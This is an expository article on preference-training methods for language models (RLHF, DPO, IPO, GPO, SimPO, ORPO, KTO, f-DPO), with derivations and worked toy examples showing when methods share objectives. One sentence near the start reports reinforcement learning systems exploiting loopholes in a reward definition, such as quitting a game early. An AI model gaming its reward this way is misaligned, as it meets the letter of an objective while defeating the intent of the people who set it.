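# Unified taxonomies of LLM alignment algorithms and whether shared objectives can organise them

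## How models are trained on preferences and what "the same method" can mean

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards responses that people, or other models used in place of people, prefer. This stage follows pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next word of text from the web. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it had used to train ChatGPT when it released the model in 2022. Researchers have since published dozens of alternatives, with names such as DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and GRPO, and some argue, in a growing number of papers, that many of these are the same method in different notation.

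Whether those papers are right depends on what counts as one method, and they use several different standards for this. Telling the standards apart requires some knowledge of how models are trained on preferences.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to define the reward, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe systems that exploit loopholes in the definition, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. Nobody has a formula for a considerate reply to a worried person, but most people can pick the better of two replies, and researchers have trained systems on choices of that kind since 2011. They first called this preference-based reinforcement learning. The name "RLHF" came later, and writers still use the two names interchangeably,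 so confusion about which methods are the same predates the current acronyms.

### The RLHF pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version of RLHF that most later work starts from. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which only continued the text it was given, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. A single prompt can illustrate each stage. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day and offers two replies. The blunt reply is to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply reassures the user that panic is normal, then suggests practising once, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and resting.

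A model fresh from pretraining may give neither reply. Lambert gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model to reproduce, word by word, good responses that people have written to a set of prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT). The model then answers questions, but it gives some answers more often than others. Over many samples, it might give the nervous user the blunt reply 80% of the time and the warm one 20%. Researchers use the term "policy" for a model viewed this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

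Next, labelers rank several responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. If a labeler prefers the warm reply, the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the preferred response, and the rejected response.

A second network, the reward model, turns these records into scores. It starts as a copy of an SFT model with the last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. To train it, developers need an assumption that links scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

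$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the warm reply scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the warm reply has a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

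Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ is the one that lost. The difference $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is called the margin.

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every response's score changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand. The model also gives each response one underlying strength and treats disagreement between judges as noise around it, so it cannot represent circular preferences. Human preferences are less orderly than this assumes, and InstructGPT's own labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The formula does not distinguish a careless labeler from one who likes blunt responses.

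In the last stage the policy practises. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT's case) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels. The goal is the KL-penalised objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

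The symbol $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\max_\pi$ means choosing the policy that makes the whole expression largest. $D$ is the collection of prompts, $x \sim D$ is a prompt drawn from it, and $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is a response sampled from the policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws, so the first term is the average reward of the policy's responses.

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

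A toy case shows the trade. Suppose the two replies are the only possible ones, the reference policy gives the warm one 20% of the time, the rewards are 1.5 and 0.5 as before, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that stays at 20% earns an average reward of 0.7 and pays nothing. A policy that always gives the warm reply earns 1.5 but pays about 1.61, so it ends up below zero. The best compromise gives the warm reply about 40% of the time, for a total of about 0.80. Cut $\beta$ to 0.1 and the best policy gives the warm reply more than 99.9% of the time. (Neither figure is the 73% from the Bradley-Terry formula. That number describes the judges, while the policy's percentages also depend on $\beta$ and on where the policy started.)

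The reward model is a stand-in for the labelers, and a fairly small one: Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters to train policies of up to 175 billion. Its scores are reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for the penalty, along with keeping responses varied and stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

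### Objective, loss and algorithm

Papers about preference training use the words "objective", "loss" and "algorithm" loosely, and much of the argument over whether two methods are the same depends on what these words mean. The objective is the goal, such as the KL-penalised formula above. The loss is a function computed on actual data, which training aims to reduce. The algorithm is the full procedure, including where the responses come from, how the data is batched, how large each update is, and when training stops.

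One objective can have several losses. RLHF uses at least two, one for the reward model and one inside PPO. One loss can also be used in several algorithms. For example, when Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model, it overfitted in a single pass if they shuffled all the comparisons together, but not if they kept every comparison from one prompt in the same batch. The formula for each pair was the same either way.

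Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, the standard example of RLHF, by adding a term to the standard objective. This term rewarded the policy for staying good at predicting ordinary pretraining text. So "RLHF" can refer to different objectives in a theoretical paper and in a report on a trained model, even when neither proposes an alternative method.

### Changing the judge and changing the procedure

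Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the RLHF pipeline but replaces the human labeler with a language model. The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. A language model compared the responses using a list of written principles. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the list had about 16 principles, and humans still labeled helpfulness. Google later extended AI judgement to helpfulness and summarisation, using a process that the survey describes as structurally identical to RLHF.

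RLAIF uses the same objective and losses as RLHF, but the content of $r$ differs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that RLAIF is attractive because AI rankings are much cheaper than human ones and easier to scale up. It also points out that the designers choose principles specific enough to carry some of their own preferences. An AI judge that follows those principles might pick the blunt reply to the nervous user where most contractors would have picked the warm one.

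Google's researchers also tried direct RLAIF, which changes the training procedure as well as the judge. They dropped the reward model and had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 during training, using the rating as the reward.

Direct alignment methods change the training procedure but keep the same judge. The first widely used one was Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose loss treats the policy's probabilities, measured against the reference policy's, as if they were rewards. The policy can then train directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model and without having to generate responses during training. For the nervous user, a DPO update uses the labeler's choice directly to make the warm reply more likely relative to the blunt one.

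Most methods of this type still begin with SFT. Some, such as ORPO, fold even that into the same step.

### Online and offline

Training is offline when it uses a fixed dataset, and online when it uses responses sampled from the current policy. RLHF with PPO is online, while DPO in its usual form is offline. DPO's preference pairs may come from a public dataset of another model's responses.

The difference matters once the policy begins to change. Suppose that during training it drifts towards a third kind of reply to the nervous user, a long hour-by-hour rehearsal plan. An offline method's dataset contains no comparisons involving such a plan, so training neither rewards nor penalises it directly. An online method samples the plan and has it scored, though the score may be inaccurate because the reward model may not have been trained on rehearsal plans either. Theorists discuss this in terms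 of coverage, meaning how well the training data represents the responses that a policy may produce.

"Online" and "offline" also have a second meaning, which causes confusion. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies RLHF by how the preference data is collected. Offline RLHF has only comparisons collected in advance, while online RLHF can gather new ones during training. By that definition, a PPO run against a frozen reward model is offline, even though all its responses are newly generated. InstructGPT falls between the two. Ouyang and colleagues could collect new comparisons on their latest policy and repeat the cycle, but most of their comparisons came from the earlier SFT models.

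Neither usage identifies a particular loss. DPO can run online if a judge keeps comparing new pairs of responses from the current policy, which changes the algorithm but not the loss.

### Why the variants multiplied

DPO made new methods easier to invent, because a researcher can alter it by changing one line of code and reusing a public dataset, whereas altering RLHF requires running several models at once and sampling from one of them throughout training. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the many variants of DPO to its simplicity and robust performance. Each variant addresses a particular complaint. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one to reduce overfitting. SimPO removes the reference policy and corrects for length. KTO accepts single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. Lambert, who helped build some of the first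 strong DPO models, writes of "never-ending variants" through 2024.

Each method came with a paper that reported an improvement. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, points out that every paper used its own base models, datasets and tests, so the reported gains cannot be combined into a ranking. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, similarly complain that the literature is fragmented and that it is hard to tell which design choices matter.

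Tuning makes this worse. By Lambert's account, DPO appeared in May 2023 but produced no clearly important model for months, until several groups found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in each update), with no change to the loss. Anyone who compared DPO with a rival that summer at the old learning rate could have attributed a result to the method when the learning rate had caused it.

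### Five senses of "the same method"

If many of the variants are actually one method, much of this confusion disappears. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) asks whether switching from one method to another changes anything that matters to a practitioner. The answer depends on which of these claims is being made.

- Same ideal policy: with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, both methods would end at the same distribution over responses. Rafailov and colleagues claim this for DPO and RLHF, given the Bradley-Terry model.
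- Same loss up to rewriting: algebra turns one formula into the other. Some papers write the reward model's loss as $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ and others as $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the margin, and the two always give the same number.
- Same form of gradient: each training step moves the model's parameters by a recipe of the same shape. SFT and reinforcement learning both add up terms that make particular responses more or less likely, with a fixed weight on each response in SFT and a weight that depends on reward in reinforcement learning.
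- Same place in the pipeline: the methods take the same inputs and fill the same slot. DPO and SimPO both start from an SFT model and a fixed set of preference pairs and return a finished policy.
- Same measured behaviour: the trained models score alike on some test. Labelers might, for instance, prefer each model's responses to those of a fixed baseline equally often.

Showing that two methods are the same in one of these senses does not show that they are the same in another. The most tempting mistake is to infer the same measured behaviour from the same ideal policy. Methods that share an ideal policy are only guaranteed to reach it with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. An actual run trains on a finite set of pairs for a limited time, so the resulting models can still behave very differently when training stops.

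Sharing a form of gradient is an even weaker sense of "the same method". SFT on a dataset that contains both replies to the nervous user teaches the policy to give both, while reinforcement learning teaches it to favour whichever one scores higher. The two updates have the same form, and the difference in what the policy learns comes entirely from how much weight each update gives to each reply.

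We also can't infer a policy's training loss from its behaviour. Two policies can beat the same baseline equally often, one because its replies are warmer and the other because its replies are more accurate.

In the strictest sense, two methods have the same loss if their formulas give the same number for every policy and every dataset. The formulas then also have the same gradients and the same minimum. Papers often use a looser standard. Gaikwad counts two objectives as equivalent when they agree on which responses are better and on the best possible decisions, and by that test groups DPO with SPPO, which was derived from game theory. Gaikwad also warns that objectives equivalent in this sense can have gradients of different sizes and can lead training to different parameters. Even methods with strictly identical losses can differ in their learning rates and in the source of their responses.

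A single table can mix different senses of "the same method". In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) sort methods by their preference model, their form of regularisation, whether they need a reference policy, and whether their data is online or offline. These columns describe components and places in the pipeline. In the caption, they add that every method listed is an instance of one general framework. That is a claim about objectives, and it needs a derivation that the columns do not provide.

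## Deriving DPO and its variants from one objective

The claim that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy comes from a derivation of about five lines. Most later attempts to unify preference methods change one part of this derivation, such as the penalty or the reference policy.

### From the KL-penalised objective to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose the reward is known. The KL-penalised objective for that prompt is a sum over every possible response:

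$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, both terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and defines a proper distribution:

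$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the reference policy and the reward, so training cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

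Here is the calculation for three responses with $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Ideal probability | Log of ideal ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.79$. The ideal policy scores $\log Z = 1.03$ on the objective, while the reference policy scores 0.70 and a policy that always answers C scores 0.39.

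With three responses nobody needs to train anything. A language model has an astronomical number of possible responses, and $Z(x)$ sums over all of them, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$ by sampling. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

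The awkward $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. It therefore cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In the last column of the table, the log-ratios rise by exactly 1 from A to B and from B to C, just as the rewards do. Each log-ratio is lower than its reward by 1.03, which is $\log Z$. Shifting every reward by the same constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the ideal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a shifted version of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so writing rewards this way rules none of them out.

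Nobody has $\pi^*$, so the final step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and fits it to the recorded choices as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, with the implicit reward $\hat r$ as the score. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with weight $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference are identical. It falls to about 0.05 when the implicit reward of $y_w$ is higher by 3, and rises to about 0.95 when that of $y_l$ is higher by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

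Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) object in *f-PO* that the derivation assumes an optimal policy, which a model early in training does not have. I think this is only half right as a criticism of the algebra. The substitution is valid at every step because any policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, but a half-trained policy's implicit reward does not yet fit the data.

The equivalence of DPO and RLHF also depends less on the Bradley-Terry assumption than papers often suggest. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same ideal policy even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as RLHF fits its reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and that loss has a minimum. The loss has no minimum when judges are unanimous, and that case led Azar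 and colleagues to a different method.

### ΨPO and the origin of IPO

Azar and colleagues wrote an objective that contains preference probabilities and no reward at all. They named it ΨPO, after a function $\Psi$ that the designer chooses:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. The first term behaves like an average reward, where a response's reward is $\Psi$ applied to the probability that it is preferred to another response drawn from $\mu$. The closed-form solution above therefore still applies.

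Let $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of $q$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ are $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(x,y)$ minus a term that does not depend on $y$, so the optimal policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO.

If $\Psi$ is the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$, a response's reward is its average win rate and the method is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). When A, B and C from the table are compared with opponents drawn from the reference policy, their win rates are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. With $\beta = 1$, IPO's ideal probabilities are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, far from DPO's 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Lowering IPO's $\beta$ to 0.2 gives 0.17, 0.30 and 0.52, which is close to DPO but not identical. So ΨPO covers DPO and IPO with one formula, but their ideal policies differ.

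To train with IPO, one needs a loss that works on recorded pairs. Write $h$ for the difference between the log-ratios of the winning and losing responses:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

For the ideal IPO policy, the same difference between any two responses equals the gap between their win rates divided by $\beta$. Nobody knows the true win rates, but Azar and colleagues show that regressing on individual recorded choices has the same solution on average. Counting every pair in both orders then simplifies the loss to

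$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

They prove that the solution is unique if $\mu$ and the reference policy can produce the same set of responses. If the dataset leaves out a response that the reference policy can produce, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, which is an early sign of the coverage problem.

### What happens when every judge agrees

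Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and every judge prefers the first. DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which is about 0.0067 when $\beta h$ is 5 and 0.00005 when $\beta h$ is 10. The loss keeps falling as the margin $h$ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises it. Training therefore keeps increasing $h$, ever more slowly, towards a policy that always gives the first response. This happens for any positive $\beta$, so setting $\beta$ to 100 to keep the policy near the reference only delays it.

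IPO's loss is lowest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$ and rises again beyond that point. The ideal policy gives the first response 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 99.3% when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 51% when $\beta$ is 10.

Azar and colleagues checked this with a dataset of three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged to always choosing A at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large.

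Preference data often records unanimous judgments, even though people rarely all agree, because few judges compare each pair of responses. If only one person compares a pair, the record is necessarily unanimous. Even with three judges, a response that 80% of people prefer wins all three votes about half the time.

RLHF has the same flaw in theory, since a perfectly fitted reward model would need an infinite gap between the two scores. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because reward models underfit, partly due to regularisation, and the resulting finite scores keep the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it. The proof that the two methods share an optimal policy does not account for this difference.

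Their evidence comes from toy problems with three or four responses and no prompts. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar prompts may limit the margin even when each pair has only one label.

### Generalized Preference Optimization

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, started from a different observation. Fitting a reward model is a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one won. Statisticians have studied losses for such problems for decades, and any of them can take DPO's margin as input:

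$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta h)\big]$$

- DPO uses the logistic loss, $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, familiar from logistic regression.
- IPO uses the squared loss, $f(z) = (z-1)^2$.
- SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses the hinge loss, $f(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$, familiar from support vector machines.

Tang and colleagues get new methods by plugging in other losses, such as the exponential loss from the AdaBoost algorithm. They require $f$ to be convex and to slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by favouring the winner. (One of their examples, the Savage loss, breaks the first rule. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a convex function on the whole number line cannot do that unless it is constant.)

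GPO and ΨPO are easy to confuse, and the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* uses the name ΨPO for the GPO formula. ΨPO maximises an objective in which $\Psi$ transforms the probability that judges prefer a response, whereas GPO minimises a loss in which $f$ transforms the policy's own margin on a recorded pair. Both families include DPO, where $\Psi$ is the log-odds and $f$ is the logistic loss, and IPO, where $\Psi$ is the identity and $f$ is the squared loss.

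A single pair of responses shows how much the choice of $f$ matters. The table gives the value of $\beta h$ that minimises each expected loss when a given share of judges prefers the first response.

| Judges who prefer the first response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | no finite value | 1 | 1 or more |

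DPO's margin is the log-odds of the judges' preference. IPO's is the difference between the shares of judges who prefer each response. SLiC's depends only on which response the majority prefers, so a 60% majority and a 99% majority produce the same policy.

Tang and colleagues prove an "equivalence of optimal solutions" between two ways of using the same $f$. Training a policy directly with $f$ has the same ideal result as training a reward model with $f$ and then optimising the KL-penalised objective against it. The theorem does not show that DPO, IPO and SLiC, which use different choices of $f$, are equivalent to one another.

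The framework does explain something about $\beta$. Near the start of training $h$ is small, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2$$

The linear term favours the winning response and the quadratic term keeps the policy near the reference, so every smooth loss in the family initially behaves like IPO. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ measures the strength of the quadratic term relative to the linear one. It is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO should need a larger $\beta$ than IPO for the same regularisation. Further from the reference, the tail of $f$ determines how each loss behaves. The squared loss reduces an excessive margin, the hinge loss leaves it unchanged, and the logistic and exponential losses keep increasing it.

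Tang and colleagues tested this on a summarisation task, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The losses reached similar best win rates at similar distances from the reference policy. The squared loss did best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. This difference is in the predicted direction but larger than expected from the expansion alone. Comparing DPO with IPO at a single shared $\beta$ would therefore show a difference that disappears when $\beta$ is tuned for each loss.

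Even copying $\beta$ from one paper to another is risky, because papers define IPO's target for $h$ differently. Azar and colleagues and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) set it at $1/(2\beta)$, while Tang and colleagues set it at $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 under the first convention and 10 under the second.

The quadratic term measures the policy's distance from the reference on responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty it resembles measures that distance on the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues built a small example in which reducing the quadratic term leaves the policy stuck far from the reference.

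SLiC's place in the family needs some trimming. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \eta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $\delta$ is the required margin and $\eta$ sets the weight of an added SFT term. This formula has no reference policy. Tang and colleagues put one into the margin and set the SFT term aside, so their family contains SLiC's hinge loss but not the whole method.

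### SimPO, ORPO and KTO

Other methods drop an assumption that every member of GPO shares.

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,a(x,y_w) - \beta\,a(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad a(x,y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

The length $|y|$ is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process, so $a$ is a response's average log-probability per token. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. Suppose the nervous user's blunt reply has 25 tokens and a log-probability of −50, while the warm one has 80 tokens and a log-probability of −80. The blunt reply is far more probable as a whole, but the warm reply averages −1 per token and the blunt one −2, so SimPO gives the warm reply the higher score.

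Han and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as a stand-in for the reference policy's part of DPO's margin, but that part differs for every pair, while $\gamma$ is one number for the whole dataset. SimPO also has no reference policy, and therefore no KL penalty from which to derive its loss, so the loss resembles DPO's but does not share its ideal policy.

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) drops the separate SFT stage, and the reference policy with it:

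$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the response's average probability per token (the geometric mean), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. The first term trains the model to imitate the winning response, and the second makes the winner more likely than the loser. A developer can apply this loss to a pretrained model in one stage. The imitation term depends only on the winner's probability, so the full loss is not a function of any margin.

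KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) drops paired data. Each record is a single response marked good or bad:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - z)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(z - \hat r(x,y))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ is the same as in DPO. The reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy, and each update treats it as a constant. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let developers penalise bad responses more than they reward good ones, similar to Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

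KTO's loss is pointwise. If the implicit rewards of a good and a bad response both rise by 1, DPO's loss stays the same, while KTO's loss falls for the good response and rises for the bad one. No choice of $f$ in GPO can reproduce this, because $f$ depends only on the margin between the two rewards, which has not changed.

### Other divergences

The KL penalty is one way to measure the distance between two policies. An f-divergence is a more general way, built from a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$:

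$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This $f$ is unrelated to the one in GPO. Choosing $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the usual KL penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) examines which other choices of $f$ allow a DPO-style derivation, and calls the result f-DPO.

The obstacle is the normalising term, which has to cancel. Solving the penalised objective gives the reward as $\beta f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant, plus an extra term for any response whose ideal probability is zero. The extra term can differ between responses, so it would not cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that it vanishes if $f'$ is invertible and undefined at zero, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the forward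 KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, pass this test, but total variation and chi-squared do not. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Changing the divergence changes the ideal policy. For responses A, B and C with the same rewards and $\beta = 1$, the forward KL penalty gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57. The divergence also affects how much a change in each response's probability adds to the training margin. In DPO, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's each add $0.69\beta$. Under forward KL, doubling the winner's adds only $0.5\beta$ while halving the loser's adds $\beta$, so lowering the loser's probability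 increases the margin more.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. With the usual KL penalty, it ranked 67.2% of pairs correctly. With forward KL, it ranked only 54.3% correctly, not much better than guessing, but its responses were more varied. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that a developer can adjust. Part of it could be due to tuning, though, since the best $\beta$ varied so much between losses in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

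Han and colleagues' f-PO keeps the KL penalty, and therefore the ideal policy $\pi^*$, but uses an f-divergence to measure how far the trained policy is from $\pi^*$. Every such divergence is zero only when its two distributions match, so all members of f-PO have the same ideal policy, at least with unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation. Members include DPO and EXO, a method from 2024.

Both papers say that DPO corresponds to "reverse KL", but they use the term for different quantities. Wang and colleagues mean the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while Han and colleagues mean $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which most writers would call forward KL. Han and colleagues warn in a footnote that their ordering is unconventional.

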